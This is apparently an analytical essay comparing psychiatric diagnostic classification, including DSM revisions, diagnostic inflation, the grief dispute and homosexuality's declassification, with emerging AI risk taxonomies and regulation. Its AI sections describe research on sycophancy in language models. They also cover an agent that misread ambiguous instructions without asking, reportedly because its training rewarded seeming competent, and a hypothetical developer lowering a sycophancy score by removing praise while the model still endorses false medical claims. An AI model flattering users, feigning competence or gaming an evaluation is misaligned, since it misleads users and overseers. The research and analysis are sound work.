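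His best example concerns drugs for schizophrenia. Much of the lasting disability comes from problems with memory and the control of thought, and existing drugs did little for these. Scientists had useful leads for new treatments, but DSM-IV's criteria did not include cognitive problems, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, held that it could not recognise them as a target for treatment by itself. Officials, academics and drug companies had to hold a series of meetings before the agency would accept them as a target.

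In this case a label did get in the way of research, though the obstacle turned out to be removable. Hyman's evidence on genetics is less clear. He acknowledges that the methods of the 1990s were inadequate, so those studies might have failed even with better categories. Nesse and Stein add, in the DSM's defence, that its standard criteria made possible the studies that showed how often disorders overlap and how much patients with the same diagnosis differ.

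To keep this benefit, Kendell and Jablensky sensibly suggest that funders and editors require researchers to define their subjects explicitly, because otherwise nobody can repeat the work. They should not require the official definition, or even a definition by symptoms, when the purpose is to find causes. Someone studying the biology of psychosis may do better to select people with a single symptom or an unusual test result.

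### RDoC and HiTOP

In 2013, the NIMH tried to break the link between official labels and research money. A few weeks before DSM-5 came out, the institute's director, Thomas Insel, announced that it would be "re-orienting its research away from DSM categories". It would instead use the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC), a framework that starts from basic functions such as responses to threat and reward, memory, and attention. Researchers can study each function at several levels, from genes and brain circuits to behaviour and what people report about themselves. For example, a team might group people whose brains react strongly to threat, whether they have a diagnosis of depression, PTSD or no diagnosis.

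RDoC was a research plan that clinicians could not use to diagnose anyone. Insel admitted that it might seem "divorced from clinical practice". After the press reported that the institute had rejected the DSM, he and the president-elect of the American Psychiatric Association issued a conciliatory joint statement, as Sisti, Young and Caplan recount in *Defining mental illnesses* (2013). They thought it could take decades to find out whether RDoC would produce a better classification.

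RDoC has been slow to change clinical diagnosis. Nine years after Insel's announcement, the 2022 revision of DSM-5 still defined its main disorders by their symptoms. Nesse and Stein had already written in 2012 that three decades of searching had not produced a laboratory test or scan that could confirm any major mental disorder, and that RDoC still relied on finding such markers. They also doubted that the brain has distinct circuits with separate functions, as an engineered machine would. RDoC's defenders can fairly reply that finding causes takes longer than revising a checklist. But the delay does show that it is much easier to remove poor categories from research than to find better ones for the clinic.

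Another group of researchers kept the symptoms but replaced the categories with dimensions. Their Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP) has a general tendency to mental illness at the top, broad spectra below it, and clusters of symptoms and personality traits at the bottom. Depression, generalised anxiety and PTSD all come partly under a dimension called distress. This deals with overlapping diagnoses, which were one cause of the poor agreement in the DSM-5 trials, because clinicians who disagreed about the disorder could still all record a high score for distress.

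Some evidence suggests that scales also predict outcomes better than diagnoses do. Waszczuk and colleagues followed adolescents, people who had been through trauma, and psychiatric patients. In all three groups, personality traits were a better guide than past diagnoses to who would become ill, whose symptoms would last and who would have trouble with everyday life.

The main practical objection to dimensions is that many users need a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a child qualifies for special education. The Association for Psychological Science takes this objection from a 2021 paper by Haeffel and colleagues. An official could set a cut-off on the distress scale, but would then face the problem Florida had with IQ scores. Dimensions can also mix causes. HiTOP's dimensions are based on symptoms that tend to occur together, so one dimension could combine several underlying problems, much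 as dropsy did. Anthropic's four value axes, which researchers found in a similar way, could have the same flaw.

### Taking sycophancy apart

AI researchers have begun to do for sycophancy what Robins and Guze wanted for schizophrenia. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compares three behaviours. Suppose a user says that 18 − 12 is 5. A model that would otherwise answer correctly but accepts the user's answer shows sycophantic agreement, and one that calls the user brilliant shows sycophantic praise. If the user says 6 and the model agrees, that is genuine agreement.

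A language model turns text into long lists of numbers as it works. For each behaviour, the team averaged these numbers over responses that showed it and subtracted the average for responses that did not. The difference is a "direction" inside the model, and the team could add some of it while the model was writing to see what changed.

In Qwen3-30B, pushing along the direction for sycophantic agreement changed the rate of sycophantic agreement by 16.6 percentage points on average, while the rates of genuine agreement and praise moved by about 1 point at most. The separation was less clean in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, where pushing on praise changed praise by 39 points and another behaviour by 8. Genuine and sycophantic agreement looked nearly the same early in processing and became distinct only later, even though the final answers can be identical.

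A developer could therefore train a model to stop accepting false claims and still have one that flatters people. Vennemeyer and colleagues note that many evaluations report a single score for sycophancy, which could hide such a result. They also explain that earlier researchers were able to reduce "sycophancy" as a whole with a single direction because a direction drawn from mixed examples overlaps with each behaviour in the mix. So the broad label can be useful without being valid, in Kendell and Jablensky's terms. Most of the team's data consisted of simple sums and facts. The two kinds of agreement were also separable in more realistic conversations, but the team had no realistic test for praise.

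Later work found that the right way to divide a behaviour can depend on the model. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) distinguished giving in to users on facts from giving in on opinions. They trained a simple detector to recognise giving in on facts from a model's internal representations, then tested it on opinions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the detector scored 0.91 in Gemma 3 12B, nearly as well as one trained on opinions, but only 0.61 in Llama 3.1 8B.

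So "sycophancy" in this narrower sense may be close to one thing in Gemma and two things in Llama. Baez and colleagues cut opinion sycophancy in Llama to 7 per cent when they treated the two kinds separately, compared with 14 per cent when they treated them as one. They tested only two fairly small models, and the detectors may have picked up some accidental difference between the sets of examples. But if the result holds more widely, researchers would have to validate an AI category again for each new family of models.

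### Two kinds of rigidity in one agent

Causes are harder to establish without such experiments. Jeong argues in *M-CARE* that an AI can look equally rigid for different reasons. One agent received 76 ambiguous instructions over 30 days and never asked what any of them meant, though it interpreted only 54 per cent correctly. Jeong attributes this to training that rewarded the agent for seeming competent. Another agent followed its instructions so closely that its user was less satisfied than when it used some judgement. Jeong attributes this to excessive obedience to the instructions.

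The distinction is plausible, but these cases do little to establish it. Both are self-reports from the same agent, the weakest grade of evidence on the scale in Jeong's *Model Medicine* (2026). Jeong also puts both cases in the same main category because he traces each to training. The remedy for the first case does not fit his theory very well. He expects that faults from training may need retraining, and that new instructions alone would at best relieve the symptoms. Yet after someone added a rule about asking for clarification, the agent had no failures that needed rework for ten days. A controlled comparison could show whether the two kinds of rigidity respond to different remedies. Jeong concedes that researchers cannot yet systematically tell one such condition from another.

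### Whether tests measure what their names suggest

The same problem affects the tests behind the labels. Construct validity is psychologists' term for how well a test score reflects what the test is supposed to measure. A high score on a "reasoning" test has little construct validity if the model memorised the answers.

For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 tests of language models from leading conferences. About 78 per cent of the papers defined what they were measuring. Of those definitions, 48 per cent were contested, as was often the case in tests of alignment, which use terms like "harmlessness". Only 53 per cent of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and that count is generous because it includes papers with only a suggestion that their design captured users' intentions better. Just 16 per cent used statistical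 tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

About 61 per cent of the papers also treated what they measured as a composite of several abilities, and Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the parts separately where possible. A single score for "agentic capability", for instance, might combine understanding a request with producing output in the right format, so a model could understand the request and still fail because it misplaced a bracket.

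The papers date from 2024 or earlier, and newer tests may be better. The reviewers agreed moderately on the papers that two of them read (0.52 after correcting for chance), so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, evidence is scarce enough that a regulator should not assume a published test measures what its title suggests.

### When a regulator can ignore causes

A regulator might reply that it doesn't matter whether a label describes anything real inside the model, because the outputs people complain about, such as defamatory answers or bomb-making instructions, do the same harm whatever produced them. Similarly, a food inspector can close a kitchen with rats in it without knowing how they got in.

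This reply works for banning an output. If a law forbids a model from revealing private medical records, an auditor needs a clear definition of a violation and a fair sample of answers. China's standard mostly works this way. A category such as "infringes other people's rights" can include very different failures and still be useful, because the rule forbids all of them. The reply also works for estimating how often a violation occurs, as long as the test closely resembles ordinary use.

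An agreed label fails when the regulator wants to know what a model will do in a new setting. Suppose two models both behave sycophantically in 5 per cent of test conversations. Model A gives in to half of the users who argue with it, and users argue in 10 per cent of conversations. Model B overpraises people in 5 per cent of conversations, whether or not they argue. A clinic then uses both models to answer patients who have read alarming things online, and 60 per cent of them argue. Model A's rate rises to 30 per cent, while Model B's stays at 5. Model A's failures are also more dangerous, because it now tells patients that their mistaken beliefs are correct.

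The regulator could have foreseen this without looking inside either model. It needed to know what the behaviour depends on. Auditors can find this out by varying one condition at a time, such as whether the user argues, and internal measurements might help them choose which conditions to vary. The EU's list of propensities calls for this sort of evidence.

The reply also fails when a regulator orders a company to fix a model's sycophancy. The company could lower the overall score by removing the praise, which is easy to spot, while leaving the model just as likely to endorse a false medical claim.

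### What official labels are likely to do

Officials who draw up AI categories will probably choose ones that people can agree on quickly, and those categories will often group unlike behaviours. A drafting committee can measure agreement in a few weeks, but finding out whether two behaviours have the same cause may take years. DSM-III had the same problem. The EU's category "misalignment with human values" already covers both a model that discriminates because of its training data and one that discriminates because a customer told it to.

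Researchers are then likely to organise their work around the official categories. In psychiatry this happened because a few bodies controlled grants, publication and drug approval. No similar group of bodies controls AI research as a whole. Companies fund much of the work themselves, and anyone with access to an open model can invent a new test. Academics split sycophancy into parts without needing official approval. The effect should therefore be strongest where companies have to report results to a regulator, because they will buy tests that match an official category and may not buy more informative ones that don't. It should be much weaker in universities, unless public funders start to require the official terms, as the NIMH's reviewers did with the DSM.

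Researchers could check the first prediction by measuring several behaviours in each of ten official categories on which auditors agree well, across many models. If the behaviours in most categories rose and fell together, and a remedy for one usually reduced the others, the categories would be better than predicted. Researchers could check the second by looking at the tests that companies submit five years after a list takes effect. That prediction would fail if most companies reported their own finer or different categories and regulators accepted them.

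## How categories multiply and thresholds loosen

Critics of the DSM often complain of "diagnostic inflation", but they use the phrase for three different changes. Eating disorders provide an example of each:

- The manual gains a category. DSM-5 added binge eating disorder, for people who lose control of their eating but do not vomit, fast or otherwise compensate afterwards.
- A threshold becomes looser. Bulimia used to require two binges a week, and DSM-5 requires only one.
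- Clinicians apply a label more often. Diagnoses of bulimia could double without any change to the criteria if more doctors asked their patients about bingeing.

Each change needs a different remedy. A committee can delete a category or tighten a threshold, but neither will do much about doctors who ignore the criteria.

### Counting the diagnoses

Dalal and Sivakumar report 106 diagnoses in DSM-I and 365 in DSM-IV-TR, so the list more than tripled in 48 years. A critical review, *The DSM*, gives slightly different figures: 108 in DSM-I, 182 in DSM-II, 265 in DSM-III, 292 in DSM-III-R and 354 in DSM-IV.

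The counts differ because people disagree about what to count. One person may count a disorder with three subtypes as one diagnosis, while another counts it as three. They also must decide whether to include residual categories and disorders caused by drugs. The AI manual DSA-1 presents the same choice on a smaller scale. Medicine for AI lists 45 disorders. Three of them have a total of eight subtypes, so counting the subtypes instead of their parent disorders gives 50.

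According to Dalal and Sivakumar, Mark Zimmerman and Robert Spitzer defended the growth in categories by arguing that it comes almost entirely from describing the same problems more finely. For example, DSM-5 split reactive attachment disorder in two because children who form no attachments differ in symptoms and response to treatment from children who attach themselves to anyone. If all the growth were like this, no more people would qualify for a diagnosis than before.

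Some new entries, however, cover people who previously had no diagnosis. Boysen and Ebersole (2014), in *Expansion of the Concept of Mental Disorder in the DSM–5*, point to mild neurocognitive disorder, which DSM-5 included partly as an early warning of dementia, and binge eating disorder, which filled a gap. Haslam, in *Looping effects and the expanding concept of mental disorder*, calls the spread to new kinds of distress "horizontal" and the spread to milder cases "vertical". Finding out how much of the growth is only finer division would require estimating how many previously undiagnosed people each new entry covers.

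The number of categories can also fall while complaints about inflation grow. DSM-5 merged five autism-related diagnoses into one and combined substance abuse with substance dependence. The child psychiatrist Michael Rutter, writing in the collection by Nemeroff and colleagues, noted a "very marginal decrease" in the total, though he thought there were still far too many categories for any clinician to remember. Allen Frances, who had led the work on DSM-IV, accused the new edition of "diagnostic hyperinflation". He objected to mild new disorders and looser criteria, which a count of categories does not measure.

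### Whether the criteria became looser

Small changes in the wording of a diagnostic criterion can have a large effect on how many people meet it. Boysen and Ebersole cite research in which cutting the minimum duration for generalised anxiety disorder from six months to three raised its prevalence by 18 per cent. In another study, 5 per cent of people reported a depressed mood that lasted "all day", 9 per cent "most of the day", and 12 per cent "half of the day".

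Boysen reviewed the criteria from DSM-III to DSM-IV-TR and judged whether each revision would let more or fewer people qualify for a diagnosis. The criteria became more inclusive for 63 per cent of disorders and less inclusive for 16 per cent. He and Ebersole then did the same for 83 disorders in DSM-5, where the criteria became more inclusive for 36 per cent and less inclusive for 25 per cent. Judging by the wording alone, the criteria had been loosening for more than 30 years.

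The effect on actual diagnoses was quite different. Fabiano and Haslam (2020), in *Diagnostic inflation in the DSM*, collected 123 studies in which researchers had diagnosed one group of people under two consecutive editions. Because the people are the same, this design isolates the effect of changing the criteria. For each disorder, they divided the rate under the later edition by the rate under the earlier one. If 15 per cent of a group qualify under DSM-5 and 10 per cent under DSM-IV, the ratio is 1.5.

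Across 476 such ratios the average was 1.0, meaning no overall loosening. *Is psychiatry shrinking what we think of as normal?* (Haslam and Fabiano, 2020) gives averages of 1.11 for DSM-III-R, 0.95 for DSM-IV and 1.01 for DSM-5, none of which differed reliably from 1. The criteria for ADHD and autism did become significantly looser in DSM-III-R, as did those for generalised anxiety disorder and several eating disorders in DSM-5, but the criteria for a similar number of disorders became stricter.

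The wording of a revision can be a poor guide to its effect. When researchers applied the autism criteria from DSM-5 and the previous edition to the same people, significantly fewer qualified under DSM-5. Yet Boysen and Ebersole had found it hard to see how the changes could do anything but let in more kinds of behaviour. A new symptom option adds few patients if hardly anyone has that symptom, and one stricter requirement can outweigh several looser ones.

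The average of 1.0 also gives a rare disorder as much weight as a common one. Suppose that, in a town of 100,000 people, a revision raises the number who qualify for a common disorder from 10,000 to 12,000 and lowers the number for a rare one from 100 to 83. The ratios are 1.2 and 0.83, which average about 1, yet nearly 2,000 more people now qualify for a diagnosis. Studies of hospital patients can also miss loosening, because most of those patients are ill enough to qualify under either edition. And the method cannot cover new disorders, which have no earlier criteria to compare. The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence against a general loosening of the criteria, but weaker evidence about the total number of people who qualify.

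### The dispute over grief

The most heated argument about a single threshold concerned grief. Suppose a woman's husband died three weeks ago, and since then she has been sad, tired, sleepless, unable to concentrate and uninterested in food. These are five of the nine symptoms of major depression. DSM-IV would have treated this as normal grief, because it excluded episodes of less than two months that followed a loved one's death, unless they were severe (for instance, if the person was suicidal). DSM-5 dropped this "bereavement exclusion", so a doctor may now diagnose depression after two weeks.

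Supporters of the change relied partly on consistency. Iglewicz, Seay and colleagues (2013) point out in *The removal of the bereavement exclusion in the DSM-5* that no other misfortune blocked the diagnosis. If the woman's husband had left her instead of dying, she would have qualified under DSM-IV. Reviews of the research had also found that depression after a death looked much like depression after other losses. The psychiatrist Ronald Pies added that bereavement does not protect anyone from depression and often brings it on. He also stressed the danger of suicide when doctors miss a depression.

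Opponents of the change feared that doctors would medicate ordinary sorrow. *Grief and Major Depression*, an article for family doctors, warns of stigma and needless antidepressants. It notes that nearly 2.5 million people die in the United States each year, so even a small rate of misdiagnosis would affect many mourners. DSM-IV already let doctors diagnose the more serious cases. Jerome Wakefield, a leading critic, also had follow-up data showing that people whose brief, uncomplicated episode had followed a death were not significantly more likely to become depressed later than people who had never been depressed.

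According to *Grief, depression, and the DSM-5*, every side agreed that DSM-IV was inconsistent. A committee could fix that by dropping the bereavement exclusion or by extending it to divorce, redundancy and other losses. Evidence that a death is like other losses doesn't help to choose between these options. Wakefield's evidence does, because it concerns the brief, milder episodes that the exclusion covered, and it favours extending the exclusion. *The Bereavement Exclusion Debate in the DSM-5* describes disagreement about values as well as about which studies were relevant. Someone who mainly fears a missed suicide will accept more false diagnoses than someone who mainly fears turning grief into an illness.

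In 2022 the revised DSM-5 added prolonged grief disorder, which in adults requires at least a year of intense grief. *A History of Prolonged Grief Disorder's Inclusion in the DSM*, on the blog Psychiatry at the Margins, describes substantial evidence for the disorder from several research groups. The manual had also loosened a threshold for mourners within the previous ten years, but the evidence for the new disorder is not evidence for that change.

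### More diagnoses from the same criteria

Frances has blamed DSM-IV, the edition he led, for contributing to three "false epidemics" of ADHD, autism and childhood bipolar disorder. By his account, the team tried to be cautious but made the criteria too broad, and many children got diagnoses they would have been better off without.

Recorded diagnoses did rise. For instance, the rate of visits to American doctors' offices by young people with a bipolar diagnosis rose about fortyfold between the mid-1990s and 2003. But the meta-analysis gives little evidence that DSM-IV's thresholds were the main cause. The significant loosening for ADHD and autism came in 1987, seven years before DSM-IV, whose criteria were on average no looser than those they replaced.

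A better explanation for part of the rise is that clinicians diagnosed people who did not meet the criteria. Cooper cites a study in which most children diagnosed with Asperger's disorder, an autism-related category introduced in DSM-IV, did not meet DSM-IV's criteria for it. Many psychiatrists thought their colleagues were similarly diagnosing bipolar disorder in children who were merely irritable and badly behaved. DSM-5's committee responded by adding disruptive mood dysregulation disorder, so that these children could receive a different diagnosis.

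There are several rival explanations, and each predicts something different:

- If doctors have become better at recognising a disorder, careful surveys of older adults should find many cases that earlier doctors missed.
- If doctors are swapping one label for another, the old label should become less common as the new one spreads.
- If doctors are stretching the criteria, trained assessors should reject many of the diagnoses, as in the Asperger's study.
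- If the disorder itself has become more common, surveys that use the same method each time should find more of it.

More than one of these explanations may be true, and drug marketing and access to school services can encourage the stretching. Haslam and Fabiano suggest that a steep rise in diagnoses may be cause for "real alarm" if the criteria have not loosened. Alarm would be premature if doctors had only started to apply the same criteria more freely.

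### Deletion and the "other" category

Adding a category to a manual usually upsets fewer people than deleting one, because a deletion takes something away from people who already have benefits, medical records or a research programme under that name. Dalal and Sivakumar pass on a warning that any change of definition confuses clinicians, casts doubt on whether earlier research is still relevant, and requires costly rewriting of diagnostic interviews.

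Rutter thought DSM-5 was right to merge the autism diagnoses and abandon subdivisions that most clinicians ignored or sidestepped, but he worried that some people with milder autism would lose access to services. He also regretted the removal of childhood disintegrative disorder, a rare diagnosis of uncertain validity, because without the category nobody could test whether it was valid. A weak category can survive because people depend on it for services, or because deleting it would end the research that might justify it.

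Boysen and Ebersole note that experts also tend to worry more about missing a patient than about diagnosing someone who is well. But committees do reject some proposals. DSM-5's committees turned down hypersexual disorder and mixed anxiety and depression. Clinicians in the field trials had agreed no better than chance on diagnoses of mixed anxiety and depression. Frances argued in *Chatbot Addiction and Its Impact on Psychiatric Diagnosis* (Psychiatric Times, 2025) that it was far too early to add diagnoses such as "chatbot addiction", because there were very few systematic studies.

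Residual categories are another source of growth. In *Sorting Things Out*, which examines the ICD, Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star note that an "other" entry lets people record uncertainty when a more precise label would be misleading. Such an entry can also cover many cases. Surís and colleagues report that the St. Louis psychiatrists whose criteria inspired DSM-III had an entry for "undiagnosed psychiatric illness", which fitted as many as a third of their cases.

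When many patients fall into a residual category, a committee comes under pressure to name some of their conditions. *Bipolar disorders in DSM-5* reports that doctors using DSM-IV's criteria could formally diagnose fewer than half of the patients they treated, and that many of the rest could only be labelled "not otherwise specified". DSM-5 therefore described some of these conditions, such as depressive episodes that last 4 to 13 days. It kept a residual category for everyone else, divided into "other specified" and "unspecified".

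### The growth of AI risk lists

Lists of AI risks are growing faster than the DSM ever did. The best record of this growth is the AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a database compiled from other people's lists. MIT Sloan's *New database details AI risks* announced it with over 700 risks, and Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Risk Repository* (2024) describes how they were arranged. Later figures appear in *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) and MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*.

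| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Source lists | 43 | 74 |
| Risks | over 700 | 1,725 |
| Subdomains | 23 | 24 |
| Domains | 7 | 7 |

One update to the MIT AI Risk Repository added about 200 entries from nine new lists (*Repository Update*, 2025). But the total counts descriptions rather than distinct risks. Slattery and colleagues note that different words often describe the same concern, so if ten lists each mention privacy, the database may gain ten entries for one risk.

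Nearly all the new entries fitted into the existing subdomains, which suggests that most of the growth is repetition or finer division, much as Zimmerman and Spitzer said of the DSM. However, a subdomain as broad as "false or misleading information" could absorb a new kind of risk without anyone noticing. The safety test AIR-Bench 2024, which its developers built from government rules and company policies, is similarly divided, with four categories at the top level and 314 at the finest.

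China's official list has not grown in the same way. The Standardization Administration of China developed its 31-risk standard from a February 2024 technical document that listed the same number. Every provider must write test questions for each entry in the Chinese list, whereas adding an entry to a research database takes almost no work.

The Chinese list can cover new harms without getting longer, because four of its five groups end with an "other" entry. The test requires a provider to write at least 140 questions for these four entries, and the provider decides which unnamed risks to ask about. If many failures turn up under "other", officials will have a reason to name the common ones in the next edition. DSA-1 has no "other" entry, so an auditor who finds an unfamiliar fault must force it into one of the 45 disorders or leave it unlabelled.

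### False alarms across many categories

Adding categories makes a faultless model more likely to fail at least one test. Suppose an auditor tests such a model separately for each category, and each test has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly reporting a fault. If the errors are independent, the model's chance of passing all *n* tests is 0.99ⁿ, so its chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

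| Categories | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 31 | 27% |
| 45 | 36% |
| 314 | 96% |

Real errors are unlikely to be fully independent. A judge that misreads satire may wrongly flag the same model for defamation, discrimination and false information. The chance of at least one false alarm across the 31 tests could be anywhere from 1 per cent, if they all went wrong together, to 31 per cent, if no two ever did.

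China's standard applies its 90 per cent pass mark to all the sampled answers together, so a model does not fail for a fault in one category. But an acceptable answer must contain none of the 31 risks, so each category can add another chance of a false alarm. Suppose an assessor runs 31 separate classifiers on every answer, and each wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless answers. If their errors are independent, about 27 per cent of a faultless model's answers would be flagged, and it would score about 73 per cent and fail. For the model's expected score to reach 90 per cent, each classifier could wrongly flag no more than about 0.34 per cent of answers. A single classifier trained to recognise any of the risks might avoid this problem.

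Auditors can reduce false alarms by demanding stronger evidence in each category, but they will then miss more real faults. Retesting is often better, though it only reduces false alarms caused by chance. If a category counts as failed only when it fails two independent tests, each with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm across 31 categories falls from 27 per cent to about 0.3 per cent.

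### Which kinds of inflation to expect for AI

The number of categories will probably keep growing, fastest in research lists and more slowly in official ones. The conditions that made the DSM grow are also present for AI: new kinds of failure keep appearing, specialists want finer distinctions, and "other" entries collect cases that someone will want to name. Regulators may keep their main headings and add subcategories in guidance, so anyone who checks this prediction should count the most specific entries that have their own definition. The prediction would be wrong if most of the first ten official lists to be revised twice had no more of these entries than at the start.

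The number of answers labelled as bad will probably also rise, because software can check millions of answers that nobody would have read before. That alone would not mean models were behaving worse or auditors had become stricter. A regulator could check whether auditors had become stricter by keeping one old model unchanged and testing it every year. If the share of its answers that auditors flag rises while the written criteria stay the same, they are applying the labels more freely.

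A general loosening of thresholds is less likely. DSM thresholds did not loosen on average, even though the experts feared missing patients and many patients wanted a diagnosis. AI developers have the opposite interest and will resist criteria that are easier to meet, because a label can lose them sales. Individual thresholds may still loosen after a scandal, perhaps because officials drop an exception, as DSM-5's committee did with the one for grief. For example, officials might exempt role-play from a definition of deception, then drop the exemption after a model misleads someone who did not realise it was playing a part.

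Researchers could test this prediction by repeating Fabiano and Haslam's method on saved AI answers, with the same judge applying the old and new criteria to each one. If the new criteria flagged at least a fifth more answers than the old ones, on average across the first ten revisions of official lists, the prediction would be wrong.

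## How value judgements enter the definition of a disorder or a defect

Until 1973 the DSM listed homosexuality as a mental disorder. Psychiatrists could probably have agreed on who fitted the diagnosis, and the diagnosis would have passed Robins and Guze's follow-up test, because sexual orientation tends to last. But neither agreement nor stability would have shown that homosexuality was a disorder. To settle that, psychiatrists first had to decide what makes any condition a disorder, which involved values as well as evidence.

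### The 1973 decision

Drescher recounts in *Out of DSM* (2015) that clinicians who thought homosexuality was an illness had mostly studied people who came to them for treatment, and that some theories rested on studies of prisoners. Almost any group would look unwell in samples like these. Researchers who studied people outside clinics and prisons got different results. In the late 1950s the psychologist Evelyn Hooker compared the psychological test results of 30 gay men and 30 heterosexual men, none of them psychiatric patients, and found no more signs of disturbance among the gay men. Alfred Kinsey's surveys found that homosexual behaviour was much more common than psychiatrists had assumed.

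Hooker's study was good evidence against the common belief that all gay men were seriously disturbed. Kinsey's figures were less relevant, since a condition can be common and still be a disease, as tooth decay is.

Most American psychiatrists ignored this research until activists disrupted the American Psychiatric Association's annual meetings in 1970 and 1971. At the 1972 meeting, the psychiatrist John Fryer appeared in disguise as "Dr. H Anonymous" and described the discrimination that gay psychiatrists faced from colleagues. Drescher considers activism the most important catalyst for the change. Activism explains why the association took up the question when it did, but it doesn't show that the association's answer was right.

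Spitzer made the argument for the American Psychiatric Association's decision in *Homosexuality and Sexual Orientation Disturbance* (1973), which the association published with it. He proposed that a condition is a psychiatric disorder only if it regularly causes distress or comes with some general impairment in social functioning. Many homosexual people were content and functioned well, so homosexuality by itself did not qualify.

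Spitzer's opponents could reply that failing to function heterosexually was itself an impairment. He answered that if falling short of what society considers best were enough to make something a disorder, psychiatrists would also have to list celibacy, religious fanaticism, racism and vegetarianism as disorders.

In December 1973 the trustees voted 13 to 0 for the change, with two abstentions, according to Time's *An Instant Cure*. Opponents then petitioned for a referendum of the members, and 58 per cent of about 10,000 voters upheld the decision. Zachar and Kendler (2012), in *The removal of Pluto from the class of planets*, report a complaint that only a quarter of eligible members had voted. But Time put the membership at 21,000, which would put turnout at nearly half.

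Critics of the referendum often say that a vote cannot settle a scientific question, though opponents of the change had asked for the vote. Astronomers also voted in 2006, when they decided that Pluto was not a planet. They knew Pluto's orbit well but had to choose a definition of "planet", and they could not have settled that choice by taking more measurements.

Spitzer presented his definition as neutral, writing that removing homosexuality from the manual did not mean calling it "normal" or as valuable as heterosexuality. Yet a definition based on distress and impairment assumes that suffering matters and that a failure to reproduce does not. He later came close to conceding this in *The diagnostic status of homosexuality in DSM-III*, where he argued that the dispute was about a value judgement on heterosexuality, not the facts of homosexuality.

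Under the distress rule, the association replaced the old diagnosis with "sexual orientation disturbance", for people whose homosexuality troubled them. DSM-III renamed it "ego-dystonic homosexuality". Critics asked whether short people who were unhappy about their height had a disorder too. A gay man might be miserable because his family had rejected him, and the diagnosis would locate the fault in him. The association dropped the diagnosis in 1987. However, *Proposed declassification of disease categories related to sexual orientation* describes a similar entry in ICD-10, which WHO approved in 1990. WHO removed that entry only with ICD-11.

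### Gender incongruence in ICD-11

ICD-10 listed "transsexualism" among the mental disorders. ICD-11 replaced it with "gender incongruence", a marked and persistent mismatch between a person's experienced gender and assigned sex. WHO moved the entry to a new chapter on conditions related to sexual health.

WHO wanted to reduce the stigma of a psychiatric label, which was a reason to delete the entry. It also wanted transgender people to be able to get treatment, and deleting the entry could have prevented that, because health systems often need a code before they will pay for hormones or surgery. Moving the entry to a chapter outside mental disorders served both aims. That wasn't possible in DSM-5, which covers only mental disorders. DSM-5 kept a diagnosis called "gender dysphoria" that requires distress or impairment, whereas ICD-11 requires neither.

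A condition can belong in the ICD without being a disorder, because the classification has always had practical purposes. ICD-10 even has a code for a completely normal birth. A better reason to object to including such a condition is that many readers will assume that any ICD entry is a disease, whatever its chapter.

### Three accounts of what a disorder is

Charles Socarides, who led the campaign against the 1973 decision, told Time that evolution had programmed male and female to mate with each other. Judd Marmor, a psychoanalyst who supported the decision, said that calling homosexuality an illness was "a moral judgment". Philosophers have since developed both ideas more carefully.

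Christopher Boorse holds that disease is a matter of biological fact. On his account, a person has a disease if some part of the body or mind performs its function less well than is statistically normal for the species at that person's age and sex, whether or not this causes harm. Functions are contributions to survival and reproduction. *Wakefield's Harm-Based Critique of the Biostatistical Theory* (Boorse, 2024) gives the example of emphysema, a form of lung damage. As many as half of all people may have some of it, most without symptoms, and pathologists still call it a disease. For Boorse, value judgements come in afterwards, when someone decides which diseases are serious or which insurance should cover.

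The trouble with this account is that someone has to choose the comparison group. Typical hearing for an 80-year-old is poor compared with that of adults in general. Boorse compares people of the same age and sex, but if gay men were compared with other gay men, their sexual function would be normal. Statistics can describe either group but cannot determine which to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Disorder (Illness)* (2019) adds that someone must choose how far below average counts as a dysfunction.

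Jerome Wakefield, the critic of DSM-5's change on grief, thinks a condition is a disorder only if an internal mechanism fails to do what evolution selected it to do and the failure harms the person by the standards of their culture. Ordinary grief hurts, but the mechanism behind it is presumably working, so it is not a disorder. Wakefield uses the harm requirement to defend the 1973 decision, arguing that even if homosexuality did involve a dysfunction, psychiatrists could reasonably have judged it harmless as social values changed.

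His account depends on facts that nobody has. Low mood might be a broken mechanism, or it might be a useful one that stops people from pursuing a lost cause, and moods leave no fossils that could help settle the question. The harm requirement also has the odd result that, if homosexuality were a dysfunction, a man could have had a disorder in 1950 and been healthy in 1980 without changing himself, because his neighbours had become more tolerant.

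Others hold that disorder is a value judgement throughout. Wang, in *Values, Disagreement, and Psychiatric Classification*, points out that the DSM's criteria for schizophrenia require a person's work, relationships or self-care to be "markedly below" their earlier level. A clinician who applies this has to judge what people ought to manage and how large a shortfall matters. Setting a threshold also requires value judgements, as in the dispute over grief, because measurement can't determine how many false diagnoses are worth accepting to avoid one missed case. *Defining mental illnesses* compares this to the line between a tropical storm and a hurricane, which people drew because of what they care about, although the wind itself is real.

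This view makes it hard to say that a society with bad values has made a medical mistake. In the nineteenth century an American doctor invented "drapetomania", a disease that supposedly made enslaved people run away. If a disorder is whatever a community disvalues, slaveholders had diagnosed it correctly by their own standards. A defender can fairly reply that we should condemn the slaveholders' values directly, but that would have given a doctor in their community no medical reason to reject the diagnosis. This is why Boorse wants the concept of disease to have a factual core, "to block the subversion of medicine by political rhetoric".

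### Sluggish schizophrenia

Soviet psychiatrists used the diagnosis of "sluggish schizophrenia" against people who criticised the state. Andrei Snezhnevsky and his Moscow school defined schizophrenia broadly enough to include people who had never been psychotic. The sluggish form progressed slowly, often with only indirect signs and minor personality changes. According to *Politicization of psychiatry and the improvement of ethical standards in the 1970s*, this broad definition allowed psychiatrists to declare critics of the political system legally incompetent. Robert van Voren (2021), in *Mr Sluggish Schizophrenia*, calls sluggish schizophrenia the main diagnosis used against dissidents and writes that thousands of them were forcibly hospitalised.

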